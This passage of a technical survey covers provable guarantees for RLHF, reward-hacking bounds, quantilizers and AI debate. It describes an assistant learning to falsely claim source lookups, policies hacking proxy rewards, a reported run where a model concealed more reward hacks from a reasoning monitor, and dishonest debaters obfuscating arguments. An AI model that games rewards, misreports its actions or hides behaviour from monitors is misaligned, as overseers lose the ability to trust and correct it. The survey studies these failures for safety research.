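Liu and colleagues replace the set of rewards with a penalty. Their algorithm picks the policy that maximises

min_r { η · [A_r(π) − β · KL(π, π_ref)] + L(r) }.

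Here KL(π, π_ref) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the reference policy: the average, over the answers that π writes, of ln(π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x)). With β = 1/√N and η = √(24 ln(M/δ)/N)/(1 + e^R)², the theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ [√6 · (1 + e^R)² · (C² + 1) · √ln(M/δ) + 4K] / (4√N).

| Symbol | What it measures | Can the developer know it? |
|---|---|---|
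| J(π) − J(π̂) | Average true reward lost relative to π | No, this is what the theorem bounds |
| N | Number of comparisons | Yes |
| δ | Probability that the bound fails, over random draws of comparisons | The developer chooses it |
| R | Range of the rewards, which lie between 0 and R | Only by assumption |
| M | Number of rewards needed to approximate every candidate to within 1/(6(1 + e^R)N) | Yes, for a simple enough class |
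| C | Growth of the reward error between the comparisons and the answers of π | No, its definition contains the true reward |
| K | Average KL divergence of π from the reference policy | Only if π is an actual model |

If π is the best policy, the theorem bounds policy loss averaged over prompts from one known source. It assumes that the comparisons are independent draws, people follow the Bradley-Terry model, the true reward is among the candidates, C is finite, and the algorithm finds the exact optimum. A corollary shows that the bound grows k-fold if some kinds of prompt are up to k times as common in use as in training, and that there is no bound for a kind that never occurred in training.

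In a favourable case with a million comparisons, R = 1, C = 1, K = 10, δ = 0.05 and a class of 2^80 candidate rewards, the bound is 0.14, where the largest possible loss is 1. That class size matches the most compact adaptors that Lamb and colleagues used for their safety judges. A class that takes 0.8 million bits to describe, like the smallest of their LoRA adaptors, gives a bound of 12.6, which is vacuous. A smaller class tightens the bound but is less likely to contain the true reward.

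The range R matters even more. At R = 1, people would choose the best answer over the worst only 73% of the time. If they do so 99% of the time, R is at least 4.6, the factor (1 + e^R)² rises from 14 to 10,000, and the bound goes from 0.14 to 94. When people nearly always choose the same answer, it is hard to estimate from their choices how much more they value it. Li and colleagues' bound on the squared error of estimated values has a similar factor of e^(2H) for a task of H steps. For ten steps, this factor is about 490 million.

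### Coverage in real training runs

Researchers often measure coverage by the density ratio π(a|x)/π_ref(a|x), which is how much more likely the new policy is to write an answer than the reference policy. If the compared answers came from the reference policy, which is also the baseline, then C² is at most the average density ratio over π's answers, by the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the same step to separate the reward model's error on its training data from the effect of moving away from those data.

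Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, point out that the average density ratio in Bai and colleagues' training runs exceeded exp(25), or about 7 × 10¹⁰. With C² at that value, the bound of 0.14 becomes 4.7 billion, and reducing it to 1 would take about 2 × 10²⁵ comparisons. Ye and colleagues' own bound depends less steeply on coverage, but a density ratio of this size would still multiply the data required by 7 × 10¹⁰.

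More recent measurements vary widely. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a model with a billion parameters to summarise online posts. A second language model judged its summaries against human ones. The average density ratio is at least exp(KL), which gives the third column:

| Reward model and training | KL divergence | Average density ratio, at least | Wins against human summaries |
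|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with KL penalty | 9.2 | 9,900 | 40.2% |
| Ordinary, no penalty | 192.6 | 4 × 10⁸³ | 7.2% |
| Pessimistic, with KL penalty | 11.6 | 110,000 | 36.0% |
| Pessimistic, no penalty | 114.0 | 3 × 10⁴⁹ | 40.8% |

Even a ratio of 9,900 would raise the example's bound to about 640. Training for long chains of reasoning can move a model even further from its starting point. *DAPO* (2025) dropped the KL penalty for this reason, although it rewarded checkable answers instead of human preferences.

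These ratios are upper bounds on coverage error, and the actual error may be far smaller. If every candidate reward depended only on an answer's length and politeness, and raters had seen the full range of both, C could be small even for answers that the reference policy almost never produces. The last row of the table is consistent with this, since the policy moved extremely far from the reference and still did as well as the ordinary penalised one. But a developer cannot calculate C without the true reward, and so cannot tell beforehand whether the error will be far below the bound.

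Limiting the KL divergence does not solve the problem. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that such a limit does not guarantee a bounded density ratio. Suppose a policy gives probability 0.001 to an answer that has probability 10⁻²⁰ under the reference policy. This adds only 0.04 to the KL divergence but 10¹⁴ to the average density ratio.

### When raters disagree

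The theorem assumes that a single true reward underlies all the choices, but they come from many people. Suppose 60% of raters firmly want a short answer and 40% firmly want a detailed one. The Bradley-Terry model fits a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in favour of the short answer, just as it would for a single person with a mild preference. A policy that always gives the short answer then has zero policy loss, even though 40% of raters always get the answer they rejected.

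Some disagreements among raters don't fit any reward function. If a third of raters rank three answers A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A, and a third rank them C, A, B, then two-thirds prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

Ye and colleagues mention that reward models predict human choices with an accuracy of only about 70%. That figure alone is compatible with the Bradley-Terry model, under which even a perfect reward model would be right only 70% of the time on pairs of answers whose true rewards differ by 0.85. They also trained a preference model, which reads both answers together and need not assign either a score. On reasoning questions it was right 80.7% of the time, against 74.2% for a reward model trained from the same network and data. Larger versions of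 the two models scored 94.8% and 87.8%. On other questions the differences were below two percentage points. The preference model's advantage may come from reading the answers side by side, so it is weak evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

Ignoring the KL penalty, their theory replaces the reward with the goal of finding a policy that wins at least 0.5 − ε of comparisons against any other policy. With the three groups above, this policy gives each answer a third of the time. The factor (1 + e^R)² disappears because the goal is a probability. With C = 1, the earlier example gives a bound of about 0.04. However, the policy still follows the majority when 60% want short answers and 40% want detailed ones.

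The choice of raters also matters. On about 320 comparisons, Bai and colleagues' largest reward model agreed with both researchers and crowdworkers more often than the two groups agreed with each other. Developers can model some of the rater faults they anticipate. *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO Alignment* (2025), for example, adds one term for the difference in length between two answers and another for each label that may be corrupt.

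### When raters see only part of the behaviour

Suppose an assistant can look up a source before answering, and raters see the answer but not the lookup. An answer backed by a lookup is worth 1, one that admits there was no lookup is worth 0.5, and one that falsely claims a lookup is worth 0. If nine claims in ten have been true so far, raters may reasonably value any answer that claims a lookup at 0.9. Training then favours claiming a lookup over admitting there was none. If writing the claim is easier to learn than doing the lookup, the assistant may end up claiming a lookup in every answer without ever doing one.

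The raters' choices could still fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5. As with the feature mismatch in Syed and Schapire's theorem, more data does not remove the error. If the raters' valuation is off by up to b, the bound on the loss grows by 2b. Here b is 0.9, so the bound grows by 1.8, which is more than the largest possible loss.

Bai and colleagues found a related error in their reward models. The models gave a much higher score to an answer that claimed to have run a Google search and contained subtle mistakes than to one that admitted not knowing. Researchers wrote this test case by hand, so it shows that a reward model can score such a claim too highly, but not how often raters are fooled by one. Showing raters a log of the assistant's searches would address the lookup example, but only if they have time to read it.

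### Collecting comparisons during training

The most direct way to address poor coverage is to collect comparisons of the answers the policy writes as it improves. Bai and colleagues tested this with two datasets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One came from their earlier models. The other came in equal parts from those models, a model that kept the best of several samples, and models already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture, which suggests that the source of the comparisons matters as well as their number. Better answers were also harder to judge. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between answers from the earliest source and 67% of choices between answers from RLHF models.

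Ye and colleagues give a guarantee for collection in rounds. In each round, one policy is optimized against the fitted preference model, while a second searches for answers on which other candidate models disagree with the fitted one. People then compare the two policies' answers. *OPRIDE* (2026) similarly chooses the pair of policies whose values the candidate models disagree about most. The number of rounds depends on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often a model that fits all the earlier answers can be wrong about new ones. The theorem guarantees that at least one round produces a policy within ε of the goal, but the developer has to find that round by testing.

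Searching for disagreement is impractical with neural networks, so in the experiment Ye and colleagues instead drew four answers and kept the best. After three rounds, the model won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4, while a model trained on a fixed dataset won 9.4%, with GPT-4 itself as the judge. It also beat the model trained on fixed data 78% of the time, according to the preference model that had supplied its training labels. The method works well in this test, but the theorem doesn't cover the version they ran.

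A second argument is that good policies automatically provide good data. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) consider the objective with a KL penalty of weight β in *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* If a policy falls short of the optimum by a gap g, the average density ratio of the optimal policy to that policy is at most 1 + κg/β, where κ = (x − 1)²/(x − 1 − ln x) and x = exp(2R/β). For R = β = 1 and g = 0.1, the limit is 1.9, which is excellent coverage. But a penalty this strong prevents the optimal policy from changing any answer's probability by more than a factor of 2.7. At β = 0.1, with R and g unchanged, the optimal policy can change probabilities by a factor of 22,000, but the limit rises to 485 million, no better than the trivial one.

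Huang, Li and colleagues used this idea to decide when to use existing, imperfect reward models to help collect data. With an 80-million-parameter model and a reward model in place of people, their method won 54.0% (± 1.2 points) of comparisons against the same training without the existing reward models.

### Pessimism in practice

Under some conditions, Liu and colleagues' pessimistic objective is equivalent to DPO plus a term that rewards imitating a baseline, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. This equivalence makes the objective easy to implement. It requires an exact optimum and a suitably convex class of rewards, and neural networks of a fixed size generally do not form such a class. In tests on two models of about 7 billion parameters, the method beat DPO in 56% and 54% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Each test had 150 examples, so the margin of error is about 8 points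 and neither result is clearly different from a tie.

Xu and colleagues make the reward model pessimistic. They repeatedly draw 64 answers, pick the one the reward model scores highest, and lower its score relative to a reference answer while keeping the model's fit to people's choices. Picking the best of 64 answers with the new reward model raised the win rate against human summaries from 32.0% to 39.2%. The pessimistic model also prevented the collapse that followed training on the ordinary reward without a penalty (see the table above). But the final policy's win rate of 40.8% was almost the same as the 40.2% from an ordinary reward with a KL penalty.

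Their theorem compares the result only with policies that pick the best of n samples, which is a more realistic target than the best possible policy. Picking this way makes any answer at most n times as likely as it was under the base model. For n = 64, C² is therefore at most 64 if the compared answers also came from that model. With the other values from the earlier example, Liu and colleagues' bound then falls to 1 at about 18 million comparisons and to 0.1 at about 1.8 billion, which are large numbers but far below 10²⁵.

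### Design guidance or a certified number

Developers of large language models can currently use these theorems as design guidance. The theorems give reasons to collect comparisons on the current policy's answers and to distrust high scores on unfamiliar ones. Developers cannot use them to certify a numerical guarantee, because they cannot measure C or confirm that the true reward is among the candidates, so the experiments report win rates instead of values of the bound.

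The assumption of exact optimisation may also fail. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) construct a case in which the reference policy produces the best answer at least one time in six. A basic training algorithm makes that answer exponentially rare while the average reward keeps rising, and then needs exponentially many steps to recover it, even with a KL penalty. Repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest policy avoids this. Their analysis takes the reward as given, but with a learned reward, each reset could also move the policy further from the answers that people compared.

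A developer can compute a numerical bound on the finished policy's win rate by having people compare its answers with the reference policy's on fresh prompts and applying Hoeffding's inequality to the results. The calculation does not require C or the Bradley-Terry model, but the win rate does not measure how much true reward the policy still loses.

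## Bounds on the damage from optimising an imperfect reward

The bounds for preference comparisons assume that the true reward is among the candidates. If it is not, the proxy stays wrong no matter how much data a developer collects, but the developer can still limit the harm from optimising it.

This harm is usually called reward hacking. It occurs when a policy trained on a plausible proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy. *Correlated Proxies*, by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, describes a simulation in which a few self-driving cars influence the flow of human traffic. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people do. But cars trained to maximise it learned to block the on-ramps, which kept highway traffic fast and stranded drivers on the ramps.

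The remedies below all keep the new policy close to the reference policy. They measure closeness differently, and only some of the measures lead to a guarantee.

### Quantilizers

MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, introduces a proposal by its researcher Jessica Taylor. It gives the example of an AI system whose only goal is to win money on the stock market, and which has no regard for whether it causes a crash. Taylor's alternative, the quantilizer, does not pick the action with the highest proxy reward. It works in three steps:

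1. Rank the available actions by proxy reward.
2. Keep the best ones, down to the point where their combined probability under the reference policy is q.
3. Choose among them at random, in proportion to their probabilities under the reference policy.

At q = 1 this copies the reference policy, and as q approaches 0 it approaches ordinary maximisation over the actions that the reference policy might take. Let P(a) be the probability of action a under the reference policy, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) ≥ 0 the harm it does. Step 3 divides the probability of each kept action by q and sets the others to zero, so

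Q(a) ≤ P(a)/q, and therefore Σ Q(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ P(a)c(a).

If human traders cause a crash once in 10 million orders, a quantilizer that imitates them with q = 0.01 causes one at most once in 100,000 orders. The algorithm never uses c, the measure of harm, so the bound covers every kind of harm, including kinds that nobody thought to write down. The bound holds with certainty, provided the quantilizer faces the same situations as the traders.

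No other rule with the same guarantee can score higher on the proxy than the quantilizer. If a rule made some action more than 1/q times as likely as before, and only that action were harmful, the expected harm would grow by a factor of more than 1/q. Any rule with the guarantee must therefore make each action at most 1/q times as likely, and the quantilizer applies this full increase to the highest-scoring actions.

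The bound is useful only if the reference policy rarely causes harm. If human traders caused a crash in 1% of orders, the upper bound on the probability of a crash at q = 0.01 would be 1, which rules nothing out. The factor of 1/q also compounds when a system quantilizes each step separately. Over 20 steps with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2²⁰, or about a million, times as likely as under the reference policy. Ranking whole plans avoids this, but the system then has to generate about 1/q plans for each one it keeps. The guarantee limits harm but doesn't show that the true reward improves, which requires an assumption about how well the proxy tracks the true reward.

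### A bound from correlation

*Correlated Proxies* supplies such a bound for tasks with many steps. It describes a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time the policy spends in each state taking each action, with later steps counting for less:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ_t γ^t × P(state s and action a at step t).

For a policy that doses insulin, this is the share of time the patient spends at each glucose level while receiving each dose. The average reward of a policy is then the sum of μ_π(s, a) × R(s, a). The χ² divergence measures how far the new occupancy measure is from the reference policy's:

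χ² = Σ μ_π(s, a) × (μ_π(s, a)/μ_ref(s, a) − 1).

This is the average density ratio minus 1. Let r be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the reference policy. Let G be the gain in average proxy reward over the reference policy and T the gain in true reward, each in units of that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. If the new policy never does anything that the reference policy never does, then

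T ≥ (G − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) / r.

The proof rescales both rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, then subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, which leaves a remainder with variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, moving from μ_ref to μ_π can raise the remainder's average by at most √((1 − r²) × χ²). The actual rise is G − rT, and solving the inequality for T gives the theorem.

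If r = 0.9 and the proxy rises by one standard deviation, the bound at χ² = 1 is (1 − 0.436)/0.9, or about +0.63, so the true reward must have risen. At χ² = 10 the bound is about −0.42, so the theorem no longer rules out a fall in the true reward. The table shows where the bound reaches zero for other correlations.

| Correlation r | Largest χ² at which a proxy gain of one standard deviation rules out a loss |
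|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) proves that χ² is never smaller than G², so a gain of one standard deviation always requires a χ² of at least 1. At r = 0.3, this leaves almost no room for a policy to pass.

The theorem also helps to choose q for a quantilizer, whose χ² divergence is at most 1/q − 1. Suppose the task has one step, r = 0.9, and proxy scores follow a normal distribution under the reference policy. Keeping the top half gives a guaranteed true gain of 0.40 standard deviations, and keeping the top tenth gives 0.50. Keeping the top hundredth raises the proxy gain to 2.67, but the guarantee drops to −1.86.

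The guarantee concerns averages over the situations that each policy produces, and it holds with certainty if the value of r is correct. It limits policy loss only if the reference policy is known to be nearly optimal. It can also fail to guarantee any improvement, even when improvement is possible. For every r between 0 and 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy beats the reference policy on both rewards, yet the bound never rises above zero.

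### Results in five environments

To apply the theorem, they trained policies on the proxy reward minus a multiple of √χ². Nobody can compute the occupancy ratio directly in a large environment, so they estimated it with a discriminator, a network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. They tested the method on five tasks:

- In the traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true reward was short commutes.
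- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy ignored the political cost of lockdowns.
- In glucose control, the proxy favoured cheap treatment over the patient's health.
- In chat training, the proxy was a small reward model, and a larger one stood in for the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot that waters tomatoes got extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered.

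The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, with higher values being better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy, no penalty | KL penalty on actions | χ² penalty on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
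| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chat | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training on the proxy alone led to reward hacking in every task. In glucose control, the occupancy penalty recovered most of the improvement achieved by training on the true reward, while the action penalty recovered none. In the pandemic task, even the better penalty closed only about a tenth of the gap. The chat row has a single χ² result because the two kinds of penalty are the same there. That result's lead over the KL penalty is within the variation between runs.

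These figures show how each method performs with a well-tuned penalty. The experimenters reported results at the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, and a developer without access to the true reward could not have selected the strength this way.

### Why a limit on actions is not enough

Training for chat assistants usually penalises a policy for moving its action probabilities away from those of the starting policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no such penalty can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For any correlation r between 0 and 1 linking the proxy to true reward, any standard divergence between action probabilities and any way of scaling it, there is a task in which some policy scores higher than the starting policy on proxy reward minus the penalty but lower on true reward.

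In their construction, the agent starts most relevant runs in a good state and can move from there to a bad state that it cannot leave. The proxy wrongly favours the bad state. With γ = 0.99, the reference policy leaves the good state with probability 1% at each step, and the new policy leaves with probability 2%. The KL divergence between the two policies' choices in the good state is only 0.004, but the bad state's share of the discounted time spent in the two states rises from a half to two-thirds. As γ approaches 1, the divergence shrinks towards zero but the shift in time does not. Similarly, in glucose control, giving slightly too little insulin at every step can push a patient far outside the healthy range.

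When a chatbot writes one answer to one prompt, its actions do not affect which prompt comes next, so limiting the action probabilities also limits the occupancy measure. This no longer holds when an assistant uses tools or converses over many turns and its early actions change what it sees later.

### When a KL penalty fails even for one answer

Even for single answers, the type of divergence matters. A policy can have a small KL divergence from the reference policy and still be far more likely to give a particular rare answer, which can raise its proxy reward a lot if the proxy greatly overrates that answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) writes the proxy as the true reward plus an error, and calls the error heavy-tailed if its probability of exceeding a level t falls more slowly than any exponential. The paper shows that when the error is heavy-tailed, some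 policies reach an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, with no more true reward than the reference policy.

For example, suppose the error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy. A new policy raises the probability of an error above 1,000 from one in a billion to 1%, and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by roughly 10 or more, but its KL divergence is only 0.15. If the new policy instead produces errors above a million with probability 1 in 100,000, the gain is at least as large and the divergence falls to 0.0003. With a light tail, such as a probability of exp(−t), both policies would have a KL divergence of about 10.

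The χ² divergence is large for this strategy, at about 100,000 for the first version and 100 million for the second. The correlated-proxy bound requires only that the error have finite variance, which it does with the 1/t³ tail.

The result is less catastrophic than its name suggests if the true reward has light tails. A KL divergence near zero then keeps the average true reward near its value under the reference policy, so the optimisation achieves nothing, but it also does little damage. If harm is heavy-tailed, however, the same construction gives a policy that can do enormous expected harm at a tiny KL divergence.

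Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of an unbounded true reward, weakening the KL penalty makes the average true reward grow without limit. Without independence, this can fail even if the proxy is right on average at every level of true reward. For example, suppose the true reward follows a standard normal distribution and the proxy is exact except when the true reward lies between −1 and 1, where it has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. Selecting ever higher proxy scores then favours cases with large positive errors. Those errors occur only where the true reward is at most 1, so the average true reward of the selected cases approaches 1 instead of growing without limit.

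To see which case applies in practice, they tested two open reward models, Starling, which has 7 billion parameters, and another with 1.4 billion. Each model scored 30,000 random strings, and Starling also scored 16,000 texts written by a chat model. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though Starling's scores on random strings were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences that Starling overrates. The highest-scoring sequence they found scored 2.24, while the chat model's texts averaged 0.33. A policy that wrote this sequence 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 and gain only about 0.02 in average reward, so exploiting this weakness would be very inefficient.

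This is fairly good evidence that those two models do not have the heavy-tailed problem, although the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts. Even without that problem, the KL penalty may not be safe, because the errors are probably not independent of the true reward. In earlier experiments with other reward models, true reward eventually fell as optimisation continued, which the theorem rules out when errors are independent and light-tailed.

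A developer can also remove heavy tails by capping the proxy reward. For the stock-market system, though, capping recorded gains and losses would remove the incentive to avoid a huge loss, since any loss beyond the cap would count the same as a loss at the cap.

### Training against the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng go further than penalising distance from the reference policy. They treat every reward that correlates with the proxy at r as a candidate for the true one, and look for the policy with the best return under the least favourable candidate. The least favourable return has an exact formula, which gives the bound

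T ≥ r × G − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − G²).

In the earlier example, this raises the guarantee from 0.63 to 0.90 at χ² = 1, and from −0.42 to −0.41 at χ² = 10. Both bounds cross zero at the same χ², 5.3 in this case. The exact bound therefore certifies the same policies as improvements, but guarantees larger improvements.

The practical difference comes mainly from how thoroughly the discriminator was trained. In the earlier method it had received too few updates, and the resulting policies sometimes entered situations that the reference policy never reached, where the theorem does not apply. Liu, Sun and Zheng trained it more thoroughly. They also prove that, apart from an approximation term, its average error shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4) for n samples, so halving the rest of the error takes 16 times as much data. The table shows their results for the values of r they chose. The worst cases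 are in standard deviations of the true reward and exclude situations that the reference policy never reached. The earlier method used the penalty strength that its theorem prescribes for the same r.

| Task | r | Worst case, earlier method | Worst case, new method | True reward: reference → new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −51,300 | −268 | −1,004 → −750 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −292,000 | −63 | −12.0 → −11.0 |
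| Glucose (thousands) | 0.9 | −255 | −1.7 | −79.7 → −48.2 |
| Tomatoes | 0.4 | −9.2 | −1.4 | 5.96 → 8.24 |

The new method does far better in the worst case, and the measured true reward improved in all four tasks. But every worst-case value is negative, so none of these policies is certified to beat the reference policy. Copying the reference policy would have given a worst case of exactly 0, which suggests that training did not find the best policy for its objective. The traffic result implies a χ² divergence of at least 79,000, whereas a proxy gain of one standard deviation at r = 0.3 would have allowed only 1.1.

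The choice of r also had a large effect. Liu, Sun and Zheng tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case return, so r was a tuned setting rather than a measured correlation. In glucose control, the cautious choice of r = 0.1 gave a true reward of −169,300, worse than the reference policy's −79,700. A low r should in theory keep the policy closer to the reference policy, but it did not do so here because training was imperfect.

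### Stopping before the true reward falls

Training often improves the true reward at first and reduces it later, so a developer could also stop early. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* gives a stopping rule that provably avoids the decline, and bounds on the resulting policy loss. Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it.

The argument is geometric. Average reward is linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward corresponds to a fixed direction in the space of occupancy measures. A training step raises the true reward if it makes an angle of less than 90° with the true reward's direction. If the proxy's direction is at most 26° from the true reward's, any step less than 64° from the proxy's direction raises the true reward. Early steps usually follow the proxy's direction closely. Later, the policy reaches the limits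 of what the environment allows and has to move along them, at a growing angle to the proxy's direction. Training should stop when that angle reaches 64°.

The correlated-proxy bound has the same structure. It is positive when the total change from the reference policy makes a small enough angle with the proxy, measured using weights from the reference policy. A correlation of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26°. The early-stopping rule can lose much of the possible improvement because it has to allow for the worst true reward within the assumed angle of the proxy. It also requires an upper limit on that angle, which, like r, depends on the unknown true reward.

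### Where the correlation comes from

A developer can estimate r by having people score a sample of the reference policy's behaviour by the standard they care about, then computing the correlation between those scores and the proxy. Liu, Sun and Zheng suggest using Fisher's z-transformation to calculate the margin of error. With 100 independent scores and a measured correlation of 0.90, the lower limit at 95% confidence is about 0.86. Using this limit turns the theorem into a high-confidence guarantee, and for a proxy gain of one standard deviation it reduces the largest safe χ² only from 5.3 to 3.9. For a chat assistant, the developer should first subtract the reference policy's average reward on each prompt, because comparisons leave a constant for each prompt undetermined.

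The sample used to estimate the correlation can miss rare disasters. Suppose the measured correlation of 0.9 is right for ordinary behaviour, but one action in 10,000 causes a disaster worth 100 standard deviations, which the proxy does not capture. These disasters contribute as much variance as all ordinary behaviour together, so the real correlation is only 0.64 and the largest safe χ² is 1.7. A sample of 100 actions has a 99% chance of containing no disaster, and Fisher's formula, which assumes roughly normal data, would not reveal the error. The people scoring the actions may also make mistakes, for instance if they cannot see whether an assistant really looked up a source. The estimate then measures the proxy's correlation with their mistaken scores.

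A correlation measured at the start can also weaken during training. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

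Mentions of hacking in the model's reasoning were a good proxy at first, accompanying 89% of hacks, but by the end they accompanied only 64%. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, such mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The comparison does not show whether it also caused the increase in hacking. Dragan and Popa give the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. A developer who used the initial figure to estimate how many hacks a monitor would miss would have expected about one in nine, but the trained model concealed more than one in three.

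## Guarantees from debate when people cannot check the answer themselves

The bounds on learned rewards assume that a person can look at some behaviour and judge it. Nobody can do this reliably when the behaviour is a program of 100,000 lines or a research paper that would have taken an expert weeks to produce. Debate is a proposal for getting a correct training signal anyway. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, describe it as a game:

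1. Two models see the same question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
3. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner.
4. One model's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each of them for exposing the other's errors.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical question about people and tasks, but they also show why a short debate can settle the result of a very long calculation.

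### One disputed step

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are from 1 to 16. The answer is 6, but one model, Alice, says 7. The rules require Alice to split the range in half and state a count for each half. The two counts must add up to 7, so at least one is false. The other model, Bob, picks a half to dispute, and Alice has to split it the same way.

| Disputed range | Alice's count, lower half | Alice's count, upper half | Bob disputes |
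|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 (claimed 7) | 1–8: 4 | 9–16: 3 | 9–16 |
| 9–16 (claimed 3) | 9–12: 1 | 13–16: 2 | 13–16 |
| 13–16 (claimed 2) | 13–14: 1 | 15–16: 1 | 15–16 |
| 15–16 (claimed 1) | 15: prime | 16: not prime | 15 |

The judge checks a few additions and one number. Since 15 is 3 × 5, Alice loses. For a range up to about a billion, the debate takes 30 rounds instead of 4, and the judge still tests only one number. The final question could also be a matter of human judgement, such as whether a particular contract clause is unfair.

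Irving and colleagues generalise this by replacing the person with any algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. If a single model supplies an answer with evidence, such a judge can handle the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to check. With a debate, the judge can handle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The proof uses the standard fact that the answer to a PSPACE problem is yes exactly when Alice has a first statement such that, for every reply by Bob, she has a second statement, and so on, after which the judge says yes. This is also the condition for Alice to have a winning strategy, so perfect play gives the right answer.

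The judge does not have to read the whole debate. According to *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the number of places the judge must look up in the transcript grows only logarithmically with the question's length, for essentially the same class of problems.

The theorem's weakness is that it assumes perfect play. Bob found the false half because he knew the true counts. In general, the honest player may need exponentially many steps to do this, so the theorem describes players nobody could build.

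### Doubly-efficient debate

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) limits the honest player to a realistic amount of computation. In its simplest protocol, one model, Alice, writes out every step of the calculation. A second model, Bob, names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. The judge may also question separate copies of each model, which makes it harder for a model to keep a false account consistent.

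For a calculation of T steps, the honest player needs time proportional to T log T, little more than the calculation itself takes. It then wins on every question in the class, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays the same however long the calculation is.

A further theorem allows for disagreement between people. At each step that calls for human judgement, Alice must state the probability that a person would say yes. If Bob objects, the judge asks many people that one question and compares their answers with Alice's figure. Let K measure how sensitive the conclusion is, so that if no probability changes by more than x, the chance of a yes at the end changes by at most Kx. The honest player then wins at least 60% of debates on any question, and a majority vote over about 230 independent debates would raise this to 99%.

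The number of human judgements in one debate is now proportional to K², so it is constant for a given K but can still be large. With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million answers to the disputed question, because Alice's figure has to be right to within 1/600. Hoeffding's inequality alone would give a requirement of about 830,000 at that precision. A computer has verified a version of the proof, but a developer would have to accept a much cruder check than the one in the theorem.

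The theorem applies only if Alice writes out an argument that people could check in full, given enough time, which excludes answers that a model reaches without one. It also requires both models to predict human judgements very accurately, and Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras acknowledge that this assumption may be too strong.

Debate protocols use two competing models because the classical theorems about a single prover fail once a calculation can query a black box such as human judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for such calculations.

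### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step takes a lot of work, which the splitting game avoids by expanding only the disputed part. With realistic players, however, a dishonest player can split an easy question into parts so hard that neither player can find the false one. This flaw is known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice says that a number several hundred digits long is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both players can use a quick test to learn that the number is composite, but there is no known efficient method for finding its factors. Alice divides the possible factors into ten intervals and says of each one that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these statements is false, but he cannot tell which, so he will probably dispute a true one and lose. The same problem arose unplanned in earlier experiments with human debaters.

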